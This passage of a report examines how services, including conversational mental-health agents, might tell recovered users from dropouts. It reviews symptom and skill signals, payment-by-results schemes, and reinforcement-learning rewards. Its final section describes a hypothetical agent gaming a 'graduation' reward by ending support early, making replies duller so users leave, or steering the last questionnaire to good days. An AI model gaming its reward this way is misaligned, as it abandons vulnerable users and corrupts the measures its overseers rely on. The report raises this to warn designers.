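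| The user handles attacks alone again | Resumes fading one stage at a time |

A rise of 4 points could be measurement error, since Bisby and colleagues calculated that a reliable change on the GAD-7 requires 6 points. But restoring help by mistake does little harm, and waiting for certainty could leave someone struggling for weeks. Some users will exaggerate their problems to get the full agent back, as some of Tutor B's learners may have done, and the service should accept those mistakes too.

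The trial would need to report how often this rule restored support. If most of the fading group got the full agent back, similar GAD-7 scores in the two groups would only show that people who get much the same help do about equally well.

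## Combining signals to classify a departure

A trial can show whether fading helps people on average, but a service still has to decide what to do about each user who stops using the app. It can't phone all of them, so it would help to estimate from existing records who has probably graduated. Several signals might help with this, though none is reliable by itself.

### Symptoms and use before the last visit

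The best-supported signal of graduation is probably a symptom score that fell and stayed low before the person began using the app less. *Risk factors for relapse and recurrence of depression in adults*, a review of earlier reviews, found strong evidence that people with leftover symptoms after treatment are more likely to relapse. A final PHQ-9 score of 3 is therefore more reassuring than a final score of 9, even if both people improved by the same amount. Two low scores a fortnight apart are stronger evidence than one, because a single low score may only reflect a good week.

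But somebody with a low symptom score may feel well without having learned any skills. Hetrick, Berk and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive-behavioural therapy skill acquisition*, followed about 150 Australians aged 15 to 25 with depression. All were offered weekly CBT for up to 12 weeks, plus an antidepressant or a placebo, and filled in a questionnaire about their CBT skills. Nearly half (47.6%) gained almost no skill, 42.2% gained a moderate amount and 10.1% gained a lot. Depression eased at much the same rate in all three groups, so symptom scores could not have shown who had learned the most. The top group had only about 15 people, though, so the study could have missed a real difference.

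A service has little reason to read either a taper or an abrupt stop as good news. A person who needs less help should open the app less, but Joel tapered exactly as Marta did, and the SilverCloud patients whose use fell most steeply did rather well. The shape of the decline also depends partly on temperament. Smith, Mangelsdorf and colleagues (2025) studied 6,967 young Australians in *User Character Strengths and Engagement Prediction on a Digital Mental Health Platform*. Those who scored higher on a group of traits labelled "social harmony" used the platform more at first but tailed off faster, while those higher on "positive determination" used it less at first but more steadily, though these effects were small.

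### What people write, and what they tick off

Conversational agents have evidence that most courses lack, because users describe their experiences in their own words. Suppose a user asks in week one how to stop a panic attack, and in week five mentions that she had one on the bus and stayed on. The change from asking for help to reporting what she did alone comes close to the definition of graduation.

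The evidence for this signal is indirect. *Suitability of Text-Based Communications for the Delivery of Psychological Therapeutic Services*, a review, reports that clients did better when their language became more reflexive (making sense of their experience) and less external (recounting events). That coding might count against Marta, because her news from the bus recounts an event. An agent service would need to code more specifically for what went wrong, what the user did about it, and whether anyone helped. Language models could do this cheaply, and *Therapist-patient correspondence in internet-based CBT for chronic pain* (2026) suggests trying them, since researchers have barely studied what participants write. Nobody seems to have checked whether people who report coping alone still cope after they leave. Some users will exaggerate to please the agent, and others will cope well without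 mentioning it.

The mood and style of the last messages are weaker signals. *Natural language processing for mental health interventions* describes a study of 6,229 patients by Nook and colleagues, who grouped people by "linguistic distance", roughly how little they use "I" and the present tense. The groups differed in severity and treatment outcome, but a difference between large groups may not help much in judging one person's last message. The review of text-based therapy also mentions a study of fictional letters in which different grammatical features predicted depressive symptoms in men and in women, so a model trained mostly on women's messages could misclassify men's.

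A goal that the user set and later marked as met is direct evidence of e-attainment but weaker evidence of graduation, because Joel could truthfully tick off "fewer panic attacks" after changing jobs. "Take the bus to work alone" is a better goal because it names something to do. Goals may also help explain short use. The Woebot users whom Hoffman and colleagues called efficient engagers agreed more strongly with the chatbot about their goals by day three than other users did. However, that agreement was one of the measures used to form the groups. These users also began the study with higher resilience, so some may already have been good at coping.

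A deliberate goodbye shows that the user decided to leave, but it is weaker evidence of graduation than a planned ending in therapy, because no therapist has agreed to it and the user may be saying goodbye out of politeness or disappointment. A goodbye can also be a warning sign of suicide, so a service should check for suicide risk before treating one as a good sign.

### Testing skill and knowledge

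The signals so far mostly show how people feel or what they choose to mention. A service could instead test whether they have learned to cope. One established method is the Ways of Responding test, which the trial plan *Skill Improvement Through Learning in Therapy (SKILT)* describes in detail. Patients imagine three difficult situations and describe what they would think and do. Raters sort the answers into 25 categories, and the score is the number of helpful responses minus the number of depressive ones.

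Suppose a friend cancels dinner. A patient answers that the friend is probably tired, that she would suggest another day, and that people always let her down. The first two responses each add a point and the third subtracts one, so she scores 1. After treatment, patients get three new situations so that they can't repeat their earlier answers. Raters agree closely on the scores, with reliability between 0.91 and 0.98. However, the test measures what people expect to do while they are calm, which may differ from what they do when their heart is racing.

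Jackson, Calear and colleagues (2023), in *Skill Enactment and Knowledge Acquisition in Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, found that only 29 of 456 eligible papers (6.4%) reported any measure of whether people used the skills a programme taught. Of the 12 studies that compared skill use with mental health after treatment, 10 found at least one positive link. That criterion is fairly easy to meet, because a study could test several links and needed only one to hold.

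Records of people facing feared situations may be one of the more useful entries in a usage log. The number of times people logged doing this was associated with improvement in four of five analyses, mostly of treatments for social anxiety. Exercises in challenging thoughts were associated with improvement in one of six analyses, and relaxation tools in none of three. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that logs miss practice outside the app, such as planning a pleasant outing in an ordinary calendar instead of the app's planner.

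Knowledge quizzes are easier to run but have done worse. Knowledge gains didn't go with improvement on the main outcomes in any of the four studies that Jackson and colleagues found. *The Role of Learning Support and Chat-Sessions*, a trial with anxious adolescents, also found that learning more didn't predict success six months later. *Therapist Experience and Knowledge Acquisition in Internet-Delivered CBT for Social Anxiety Disorder* found only small links between knowledge gain and outcome. People only have to recognise the right answer on a multiple-choice quiz. Many also know most of the answers beforehand, since people in these programmes typically got only one or two more items right afterwards.

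### Does skill predict lasting benefit?

A skill measure is most useful here if it predicts how people do after they leave. In *The relationship between posttherapeutic Cognitive Behavior Therapy skills usage and follow‐up outcomes*, Eilert, Wogan and colleagues (2022) cite earlier studies, mostly of face-to-face treatment, in which people who practised their skills more after treatment relapsed less. They tested this for iCBT with 206 English patients, who reported every three months for a year how often they used CBT skills. The average score stayed close to 23 on a scale from 0 to 48.

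People who used the skills more frequently had fewer symptoms at the time, but skill use didn't consistently predict how they were doing three months later. More use at three months was associated with slightly less anxiety at six, while more use at nine months was associated with slightly worse daily functioning at twelve. Eilert and colleagues suggest that three months may be too long a gap, since a skill might help within hours or days.

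Frequency is also an awkward measure. Several questions, such as how often someone planned a pleasant activity, are about things people do anyway when they aren't depressed. The questionnaire has no questions about relaxation, so it would miss Marta's breathing exercise. Even a count that included the exercise could mislead, because she may hardly use it in a month when nothing sets off her panic and still be able to use it when she needs it.

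Stronger evidence that skill protects people comes from face-to-face therapy for recurrent depression. In *Do Cognitive Therapy Skills Neutralize Lifetime Stress to Improve Treatment Outcomes*, Vittengl, Stutzman and colleagues (2020) studied 276 patients. Those who had been through many stressful events, such as abuse or serious illness, were less likely to respond to therapy and more likely to relapse if they did respond, but only when their therapy skills were fairly weak. This fits the idea that skill matters most for people with difficult lives. However, the events happened before treatment, so the study doesn't show how people handled new setbacks. Vittengl and colleagues also want others to replicate it before clinics rely on it.

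### The next setback, and coming back

The most direct test of graduation is what a person does at their next setback, but that setback usually comes after they have left. Some services will try to use return visits as a substitute, assuming that people who come back had not graduated.

Suppose Marta is nervous about a flight she has to take in month five. The night before, she opens the app, does the breathing exercise once and closes it. On the plane, she has a panic attack and gets through it alone. A retention report would list her as a recovered customer, and an analyst looking for relapses might list her as a failed graduate. Neither label fits, because she knew which tool she needed and where to find it.

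If she instead returned every night for a month and needed the agent to talk her through each attack, she would probably need more help. The pattern of use after a return is more informative than the return itself. Even so, a four-minute visit could also mean that Joel tried once more and gave up. A service can ask returning users what brought them back and count the visit as neither success nor failure until they answer.

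Never coming back is no better as a sign of success. *Validation of a patient-based strategy for ambulatory monitoring of oncological pain* describes a cancer pain app in which 16 of the 20 patients who stopped using it after more than 12 weeks had died. That rate doesn't carry over to a panic app, but a rule that counted long silences as graduations would have recorded those deaths as successes. In a mental-health service, the same rule could count someone who had lost hope that anything would help as a success.

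Here is how a service might record each signal, and roughly how much weight each deserves:

| Signal | What to record | Weight as evidence of graduation |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom path | Two low scores in a row before use fell | Moderate, but shows feeling well more than skill |
| Tapering or an abrupt stop | Dates of use | Almost none |
| Reports of coping alone | The problem, what the user did, how it ended | Promising but untested |
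| Style of last messages | Signs of danger | Almost none |
| Goals marked as met | An action chosen at sign-up | Some, mainly for e-attainment |
| A goodbye | The reason given | Some, after a check for danger |
| Skill | Feared situations faced, or answers to new scenarios | Moderate |
| Knowledge | Quiz answers | Little |
| Next setback | What the user did, asked months later | The most, but it comes late |

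### Models that predict stopping

Researchers have built many machine-learning models from this sort of data, but almost always to predict whether people will stop. In *Early Attrition Prediction for Web-Based Interpretation Bias Modification to Reduce Anxious Thinking*, Baee, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used records from 1,277 people in three trials to predict who wouldn't start the second training session. Behaviour on the website, such as time spent on a page, helped the predictions most. In *Use of Random Forest to Predict Adherence in an Online Intervention*, Wenger, Allenhof and colleagues (2024) predicted adherence to a depression programme from early use and answers at sign-up.

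*Determinants of Dropout From a Virtual Agent–Based App for Insomnia Management* (2025) examines an app whose virtual agent makes it closer to a conversational service. Of the 9,657 people who completed the first interview, 4,295 never returned for the next assessments and 551 finished every phase. The analysis compared only those two groups. It left out the other 4,811 people, who started the programme but didn't finish, and they would include anyone who learned enough halfway through.

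None of these models has a separate label for people who left because they were better. More data won't fix that, and the label can even hide the most useful signals. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, and half of them have symptom scores that fell:

| Users | Left as graduates | Gave up | All who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 whose scores fell | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| 500 whose scores stayed high | 10 | 240 | 250 |

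Symptom scores wouldn't help a model predict who stops using the app, because half of the users whose scores fell left, as did half of those whose scores stayed high. But a leaver whose score fell has a 60% chance of being a graduate, compared with 4% for a leaver whose score stayed high. This could be one reason why *Estimation of minimal data sets sizes for machine learning predictions* (2024) hypothesizes that symptom scores will predict dropout poorly and first-week logins will predict it well, although symptoms may also have little to do with why people leave.

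The reported accuracy of such models can also mislead. *EngageTriBoost* (Cho, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2026) used 108 facts about 1,673 American students at raised risk of suicide to predict whether they would use an online counselling service. The model was 84% accurate at predicting how many messages students would post, but most students posted none, so always guessing "none" would also be right most of the time. The *AUC* is a fairer measure. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the chance that a model ranks a random person who did something above a random person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The AUC was 0.52 for messages and 0.67 for logging in at all.

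*Continuous prediction of user dropout in a mobile mental health intervention program* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher AUC, about 0.95, for a model that uses both app records and the emotions in people's written reflections. The programme had only 49 participants, and the researchers expanded their data into about 429,000 training and test examples by rearranging the records and having language models reword the reflections. If altered copies of one person's data landed in both the training and test sets, the model could score well by identifying that person's data. The result needs to be checked on people whose data was not used in training.

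A service could instead train a model on outcomes, as *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT* does. That would come closer to what the service needs, but a model that predicts lower symptoms still can't distinguish Marta from the version of Joel who changed jobs.

### Adding signals together

Suppose 1,000 people have left an app, and 100 of them are graduates. If 70% of the graduates and 20% of the others had a healthy last score, that makes 70 graduates and 180 others. A leaver with a healthy last score then has a 28% chance (70 in 250) of being a graduate, compared with 10% for all leavers. Most leavers with healthy scores still aren't graduates, because non-graduates outnumber graduates nine to one.

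Now add reports of coping alone, which appear in 60% of graduates and 20% of others. If this signal is independent of the first within each group, 42 of the 70 graduates and 36 of the 180 others will show both. The chance rises to 42 in 78, or about 54%. The same calculation is shorter with odds:

later odds = starting odds × 3.5 × 3

The 3.5 is 70% divided by 20%, and the 3 is 60% divided by 20%. The starting odds are 100 to 900, or about 0.11. Multiplying them by 3.5 and 3 gives odds of about 1.17, which is again a probability of 54%.

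Real signals overlap, though. Someone whose bad stretch ended by itself will have a healthy score, and will also find it easier to report a good week without help. Suppose reports of coping alone are still found in 20% of non-graduates overall, but in 40% of those with healthy scores and 15% of the rest:

| Leavers | Graduates | Others | Share who are graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% |
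| Healthy last score | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Both signals, if independent | 42 | 36 | 54% |
| Both signals, if they overlap | 42 | 72 | 37% |

The second signal now adds much less, because it partly repeats the first. A third signal that also depends on feeling well, such as a cheerful last message, might add almost nothing. A test of skill would probably add more, since the study by Hetrick and colleagues suggests that skill and symptoms can change separately.

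The share of leavers who are graduates matters just as much. With two independent signals, the chance that a leaver is a graduate would be only 30% if that share were 4%, but 82% if it were 30%. Usage logs don't show the share, so a service has to estimate it by tracing a sample of leavers. Many people will also have no recent score, and the service shouldn't treat a missing score as a bad one.

### More categories, and unequal mistakes

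Sorting people into graduates and dropouts would force a guess about almost everyone. It would also put very different people together. In one definition that Eicher and colleagues found in their review of blended therapy, even patients who changed therapist counted as dropouts. A more useful scheme would have at least seven categories:

| Category | Evidence needed | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
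| Graduated | Handled a setback alone, and still managing months later | Leaves the person in peace, with access open |
| Better, skill untested | Low scores or a goal met, but no setback yet | Asks again in three months |
| Paused | The person says so, or the gap is normal for them | Waits and keeps their place |
| Moved to other care | The person or a clinician confirms it | Stops all reminders |
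| Worse | Rising scores, signs of danger or the person's own account | Has a human get in touch quickly |
| Gave up | The app didn't help, or the person lost access | Suggests other kinds of help |
| Unknown | Nothing reliable | Sends one check-in, and may trace the person later |

If the evidence conflicts, "worse" should take priority. Most people will start as "unknown", and many will stay there. The cancer-pain app shows why the "unknown" label matters, because patients had different reasons for not using the app. When researchers contacted 16 surviving patients who had never entered any data, five said they didn't need the app because their symptoms were under control, and eight hadn't understood how to use it.

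The two main mistakes aren't equally harmful. If a service mistakes a struggling person for a graduate, it may stop checking on someone who needs treatment. If it mistakes a graduate for a dropout, it may send an unnecessary message. In the independent example, 78 people have both signals, and 36 of them aren't graduates. Suppose half of those 36 are struggling, and that missing one of them does 20 times as much harm as sending an unnecessary message. Leaving all 78 alone would do 18 × 20, or 360, units of harm. Messaging them all would do 60 units, one for each person who didn't need the message. Leaving everyone alone would do less harm only if three or fewer of the 78 were struggling.

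The figure of 20 is invented, and a service should choose its own with clinicians and users. But unless that figure is very low, the service should send a check-in even to people who look like graduates. The check-in has to be neutral, because repeated appeals to come back could make Marta doubt that she can manage.

If the service labelled those 78 people as graduates, its total would be fairly close to the true 100, but 36 of the labels would be wrong and it would have missed 58 real graduates. To report how many people graduated, the service should publish an estimated share from tracing, with its range, and use the signals mainly to decide whom to contact and how soon.

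### What validation would take

To validate a classifier, a service would need to trace a random sample of leavers and find out what became of them. It should contact them soon after they leave and again some months later, when more of them will have had a setback. It should also settle its classification rules before it sees the outcomes. The classifier should use only signals available when each person left. Otherwise, it might appear to predict graduation from a message sent afterward.

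Each person's data should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. The final test should use people who joined later, and preferably people from a second app, where the signals may work differently. The service should check whether its predicted probabilities are accurate. For example, among people given a 54% chance of having graduated, about 54% should turn out to be graduates. It should separately report how many people who got worse were labelled as graduates, since a good average could hide a few serious mistakes.

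The service would have to trace many people. If it reached 500 random leavers from the independent example, only about 39 would show both signals, and its estimate of 54% would have a margin of error of about 16 points. It could narrow that margin by tracing a larger share of people who show both signals and giving each of them less weight in the overall total. It would still need to trace enough people from every other group to find the graduates its signals miss.

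The service would have to compare its model with a simple baseline, such as the last symptom score alone. If the model is no better, the score is the better choice because it is easier to explain and check. The service would also need to repeat this testing whenever the agent changes, and especially if anyone starts rewarding staff or the agent for the signals, because people and programs can learn to produce the signals in users who haven't graduated.

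## Services paid for successful discharge

Governments have already rewarded staff in addiction clinics, therapy services and schools for this kind of signal. They wanted to pay for improvement rather than hours of treatment, so they tied money or reputation to the number of clients who left successfully. Their records show what can happen to a measure of graduation when someone's income depends on it.

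### England's drug-recovery pilot

From April 2012 to March 2014, eight areas of England tied some or all of their drug clinics' income to results. Clinics earned this money when clients stopped using the drug they had sought treatment for, committed fewer offences, or improved in health and well-being. The largest payments were usually for clients who completed treatment and didn't return within 12 months. Donmall, Sutton and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Drugs and Alcohol Recovery Payment by Results Pilot Programme* reports that the share of a contract that depended on results ranged from 10% in one area to 100% in three.

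Evaluators compared the change in the pilot areas with the change in the rest of England over the same period, a method called *difference in differences*. It keeps a national trend from looking like an effect of the scheme. After one year, *The impact of paying treatment providers for outcomes* (2015) found that clients in the pilot areas were 1.3 percentage points less likely to complete treatment than clients elsewhere, and 0.9 points more likely to decline to continue. Jones, Pierce and colleagues, in *Does paying service providers by results improve recovery outcomes for drug misusers*, then compared the two years before the scheme with the two years of its operation, using about 303,000 courses of treatment:

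| | Pilot areas, before and during | Other areas, before and during |
|---|---|---|
| Completed treatment within 12 months | 34% → 24% | 27% → 29% |
| Completed within 6 months and stayed away for 12 | 20% → 14% | 16% → 17% |
| Of those who completed within 6 months, stayed away for 12 | 82% → 90% | 85% → 86% |
| Left without a planned ending | 39% → 47% | 41% → 41% |
| Reported no drug or alcohol use at latest review | 22% → 27% | 23% → 22% |

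Completions fell much more here than in the first-year study, probably in part because Jones and colleagues counted only new courses of treatment, while the first-year study covered everyone in treatment.

Far fewer people completed treatment during the pilot, but a clinic that published only the figure in the third row would seem to be succeeding, because its graduates were less likely to return. The percentages imply that before the pilot, about 24 of every 100 clients completed within six months, of whom 20 stayed away for a year. During the pilot, about 16 completed and 14 stayed away. The pilot areas therefore had about three fewer returns per 100 clients, but also six fewer lasting completions.

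Jones and colleagues suggest that clinics put off recording a completion until relapse seemed less likely. Donmall and colleagues heard similar accounts and found that more clients than expected were still in treatment at six months. By 12 months that difference had disappeared, but the rise in unplanned exits remained. Some clients who were ready to leave at five months may have left on their own at eight, before the clinic recorded a completion.

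One manager in an area where pay depended entirely on results described closing the cases of clients who had finished structured treatment and reopening them under "recovery support" "to enable me to be paid". The clients were still getting help, and the manager thought the extra support was working and wished the service had started it sooner. The change therefore altered the record but may also have improved the care.

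Clinics' records cover only the people they treat. In *Did paying drugs misuse treatment providers for outcomes lead to unintended consequences*, Mason, Whittaker and colleagues used hospital records for people who had at least one drug-related admission between 2009 and 2016, whether or not they were in treatment. During the scheme, emergency admissions in the pilot areas were about 7% higher than the trend elsewhere would predict, an estimated 3,352 extra admissions among 37,245 people. They fell back after the scheme ended. The analysis was exploratory and can't show why admissions rose.

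The reward may not have caused all of this. Each area also set up a separate assessment service to decide how much a clinic could earn for each client, partly to stop clinics from exaggerating how difficult their clients were, and this delayed treatment. Webster, in *The payment by results drug recovery pilots failed*, supports paying for outcomes but calls the pilots fundamentally flawed because most newcomers met "a bureaucrat" instead of a skilled practitioner. The areas had also volunteered for the pilots, though Jones and colleagues got similar results when they compared them with areas that had volunteered but weren't chosen.

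### Performance contracts in Maine

In the early 1990s, the state of Maine began judging its addiction programmes on results such as abstinence, reduced drug use and social functioning. Officials reviewed each programme's figures once a year and could improve or cut its next contract, but the state didn't pay a fixed sum for each success.

Commons, McGuire and Riordan (1997) found that reported results improved after the contracts began. However, the reports came from clinicians at the programmes whose contracts were at stake. Lu (1999), in *Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive‐Based Contracts in Health Care*, therefore divided the improvement into two parts:

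change in reported success = real improvement + change in reporting

The reports alone give only the total change, so a researcher needs a second measure that the programme can't influence to separate real improvement from changed reporting. Suppose clinicians report 40 abstinent clients in every 100 before the contracts and 55 afterwards, while an independent record shows a rise from 38 to 43. Reported success rose by 15 clients in every 100, but only 5 of those are real improvement and the other 10 come from changed reporting. Lu's statistical model is more elaborate and can work with an imperfect second measure.

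Lu found evidence of gaming that held up in most of the checks. *Financial Incentives and Gaming in Alcohol Treatment* (Lu and Ma, 2006) compared two sets of records for about 700 treatment episodes and also found more misreporting under the contracts. Clinicians reported clients' drinking at both admission and discharge, so they could exaggerate a client's progress by overstating the first figure or understating the second.

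Shen (2003) asked whether programmes had also begun to avoid difficult clients. The contracts covered clients funded by the state's addiction office, so Shen compared them with clients funded by Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Among outpatients under the contracts, the share classed as most severe fell by 7%, while it rose by 2% among Medicaid clients.

That could mean programmes turned away the people who most needed help, or that they sent them to more suitable treatment. In *Risk selection and matching in performance‐based contracting*, Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003) found that programmes under the contracts referred more clients elsewhere, and that clients ended up in treatment better matched to the severity of their illness. The effect on "dumping", or getting rid of unprofitable patients, wasn't statistically significant. Both findings could be true, because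 an outpatient clinic's share of severe cases falls whether it refers a severely ill client to residential care or simply turns them away.

Maine later replaced these contracts with a base payment plus bonuses and penalties, reviewed every quarter. *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health* (Carlo, Benson and colleagues, 2020) reports that two evaluations of the new contracts found no change in care, and that there was no sign that programmes were selecting clients.

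### The recovery rate in NHS Talking Therapies

NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, measures outcomes with patients' own questionnaire scores, which are harder for staff to alter than a clinician's report. A patient whose first score reaches the cut-off for a clinical case has "recovered" if their last score is below it. The service also reports reliable improvement, which is a change too large to be measurement error, and reliable recovery, which requires both recovery and reliable improvement.

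A course of treatment counts as finished after at least two sessions, as Wells, in *Exploring the relationship between psychotropic medication usage and Talking Therapies treatment outcomes*, explains. Here is how the three rates would treat some invented patients, using only the PHQ-9, with a cut-off of 10 and a reliable change of 6 points:

| Patient | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
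|---|---|---|---|
| Goes from 11 to 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Goes from 24 to 12 | No | Yes | No |
| Goes from 8 to 2 | Left out | Yes | Left out |
| Goes from 15 to 14, then gives up after three sessions | No | No | No |
| Attends once and never returns | Left out | Left out | Left out |

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance March 2026* (2026) gives the calculation for that month, when 57,590 referrals finished a course and 2,448 of them had started below the cut-off:

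recovery rate = 28,245 / (57,590 − 2,448) = 51.2%

The reliable recovery rate was 48.4%, below the national target of 50%, and the reliable improvement rate was 68.7%, just above its target of 68%. The pressure on services comes from these targets and the publication of local figures.

Therapists quoted in PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* accuse the NHS of making its results look better by leaving out people who drop out. They are partly right. The figures exclude people who give up after one session, but they count someone like Joel, who gives up after three, as a failure.

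The number who disappear could be large. In NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026), 1.17 million referrals started treatment during the year and 674,683 finished a course, with a recovery rate of 50.1%. If nobody else had recovered, the rate among everyone who started would be about 29%. That is a rough lower limit, because the two totals cover partly different people and some were still in treatment. The American survey of first visits to a therapist also found that some people who attend once do well. But the NHS told PoliticsHome that most people who don't complete a course have more serious problems, and if so, leaving them out raises the rate.

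There is little direct evidence about gaming. The service covers all of England, so there is no obvious comparison group. According to Pulse's *NHS claims IAPT programme had over 50% 'recovery' rate last year*, the recovery rate rose by 8 percentage points in five years and first met its 50% target in 2017/18. The rate was 50.2% in 2021/22 and 50.1% in 2025/26. Rates this close to the target look a little suspicious, but they would also occur if officials had set the target near what therapy usually achieves.

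If staff were discharging patients as soon as their scores dipped below the cut-off, we'd expect shorter courses and many recoveries with only small improvements. In March 2026, only 1,532 of the 28,245 recoveries (5%) fell short of reliable improvement, and the average course lengthened slightly over the year, from 8.4 sessions to 8.6. Services also missed the target for reliable recovery, which they probably wouldn't have done if the scores were easy to manipulate. Gaming is still possible, since a patient whose score drops from 16 to 9 in one good week would still count as a reliable recovery.

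A more serious weakness is that services don't have to check on patients after they leave, and PoliticsHome found several NHS trusts that don't. One critic guesses that results after six months would be "pretty awful", though he admits nobody knows. A patient whose bad stretch ended by itself counts as recovered, and so would Marta.

### Houston's missing dropouts

Schools in Houston, Texas, could improve their dropout figures more simply, through the reasons they recorded for students leaving. Texas schools assigned a code to each student's reason for leaving, and many codes, such as the one for moving to another school, didn't count as dropping out. Houston principals who met their targets could earn bonuses. One school, Sharpstown High, reported no dropouts in 2001–02, although 463 students had left. When state auditors checked the files of 16 Houston schools for the previous year, they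 found that more than half of about 5,500 students who had left should have counted as dropouts.

The audit had no comparison group, and careless paperwork may explain some of the errors. Still, an app service could easily make the same errors if it let staff record silent users as "moved to other care" without confirming it.

### Four distortions

A service can improve its count of successful departures without helping anybody by selecting easier clients, altering records, discharging people early or discouraging them from returning. Software trained to raise the same count might find similar shortcuts. The evidence for the four is uneven:

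| Distortion | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting easier clients | Maine's first contracts; Dutch job-placement contracts | The English pilot's clients became harder to treat | Yes, for all three |
| Altering records | Maine; Houston; one manager in the English pilot | Little sign of it in Talking Therapies | No, but Maine and Houston had a second source to check |
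| Discharging early | None in these schemes | The English pilot seems to have delayed discharge | Yes, for the pilot |
| Discouraging return | Fewer returns and more emergencies in the English pilot | Fewer returns may mean better recovery | Yes, but the meaning is unclear |

Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied private Dutch firms that helped unemployed and disabled people find work. As contracts moved towards payment only for results, firms selected clients who were easier to place, but this had little effect on the programmes' outcomes. In the English pilot, the share of clients who used opiates rose from 62% to 64%, while it fell from 66% to 63% elsewhere. The separate assessors may have helped to prevent selection in the pilot, although they slowed everything else down.

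A service can also alter its records by changing what it records or when. *Selecting effective incentive structures in health care* describes how some English emergency departments with a waiting-time target kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. In another study, clinics that were offered a bonus for helping smokers recorded more patients' tobacco use but didn't give more advice on quitting.

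The lack of evidence for early discharge is surprising, since paying services for departures seems to give them a reason to push people out. The English pilot probably avoided this by also paying services when clients stayed away for a year, so discharging someone too early could lose them money. A scheme that paid on the day somebody left might lead to early discharges.

But paying services when people stay away creates another problem. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that someone may not return because they are reluctant to seek treatment they still need. The rise in emergency admissions would fit that explanation, but nobody has shown that clinics turned people away. Under the same rule, an app's maker would lose its payment if Marta opened the app for four minutes before her flight, so the designers would have a reason to make returning harder.

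### The case for paying for results

Paying for activity also distorts incentives. A clinic paid per session earns more when people keep coming, whether or not they improve, and a subscription app loses income when Marta graduates. Lu and colleagues argue that a programme whose income doesn't depend on results has little reason to refer a client to another programme that could treat them better.

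The English pilot also had some benefits. More clients reported abstinence at their latest review, although they reported it to the services whose income depended on it. Staff in some areas said the scheme made them review clients' progress more consistently. Seven of the eight areas planned to keep some payment for results, but only one planned to keep it at 100%. They intended to count returns over six months instead of twelve, and to put more weight on the care clinics provided.

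Rewards for good care have a somewhat better record than rewards for successful exits. Carlo and colleagues reviewed 17 American payment schemes, including one at community clinics in Washington State. Under the Washington scheme, patients were more likely to get timely follow-up, and their depression improved faster. Delaware paid addiction programmes for filling their places, for clients' active participation and for completed treatment. Waiting times fell and people stayed longer, even though clients seemed to be getting more severely ill. Both results come from non-randomised comparisons.

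The only randomised trial in the review rewarded therapists who treated adolescents with addiction problems for delivering the treatment competently and in the intended amount. Therapists did both more often, but one report from the trial found no improvement in remission. Paying for good care can therefore avoid some of the problems of paying for discharge without producing more recoveries. Researchers had checked only 8 of the 17 schemes for gaming or selection, so the others may look better than they were.

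## Rewarding a support agent when users stop needing it

A company could give a conversational agent much the same incentive as those clinics had, using a score instead of money. In *reinforcement learning*, developers have a language model write many replies and attach a number, the *reward*, to each reply or conversation. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Because people can't rate every reply, developers often train a second program, a *reward model*, to predict the ratings people would give. The agent doesn't have to want anything for this to work. If curt replies happen to raise the score, training makes them more common, even if nobody intended it.

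### Goodhart's law applied to graduation

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. All four could affect a service that wants graduates but can only count a proxy, such as users who left with a healthy last score.

The *regressional* form comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the highest score tends to include an error in its favor. Suppose a service tests ten versions of its agent, each of which truly graduates 20% of users, and traces 200 users of each version. On average, the highest-scoring version will appear to graduate about 24% by chance alone. Changing the proxy can't eliminate this problem, because every inexact measure has some error.

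In the *extremal* form, a pattern that holds in the usual range breaks outside it. People who cut down from daily to weekly use might do well on average. But an agent trained to reduce use could push everybody down to zero by day three, and we couldn't infer from the old pattern how those people were doing.

The *causal* form occurs when somebody changes the proxy without affecting the goal. If a service moves its questionnaire to just after a relaxation exercise, people will get healthier scores even though they cope no better than before.

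In the *adversarial* form, someone with a different aim exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A trained agent can exploit a measure in the same way if its reward differs from the service's goal. For example, it might learn to annoy people into leaving.

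*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that which form occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when the gap is occasionally enormous. A support agent's reward could easily have such gaps. For example, a user who fills in one cheerful questionnaire and then goes silent in a suicidal crisis would count as a full success.

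### A reward that prefers the worse agent

Suppose a service gives its agent one point for every user who has been silent for 30 days and whose last GAD-7 score was healthy. Training compares two *policies*, or ways of responding to users, on 100 similar people each:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who truly graduate | 30 | 15 |
| Graduates who earn a point | 24 | 12 |
| Other users who earn a point | 7 | 33 |
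| Total reward | 31 | 45 |

Training would favour policy B, even though it helps half as many people as policy A. Both policies earn nothing for a fifth of their graduates, perhaps because those users skipped the last questionnaire or, like Marta before her flight, opened the app for four minutes. Policy B scores higher because it earns points for 33 of its 85 non-graduates, while policy A earns points for 7 of its 70.

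Checking the proxy beforehand wouldn't have prevented this, because its accuracy depends on how the agent behaves, and training changes that. Under policy A, 24 of the 31 points (77%) come from real graduates, so a team that tested the proxy on A's users would have thought it fairly accurate. Under policy B, the figure is 27%.

Policy B could earn its 33 false points in several ways:

- It could end support early, declaring the work finished after the first good score and before the next bad week.
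- It could become less pleasant, with shorter and duller replies, until people drift away.
- It could steer the last questionnaire, by offering it only on good days or by telling users how well they are doing just before they fill it in.
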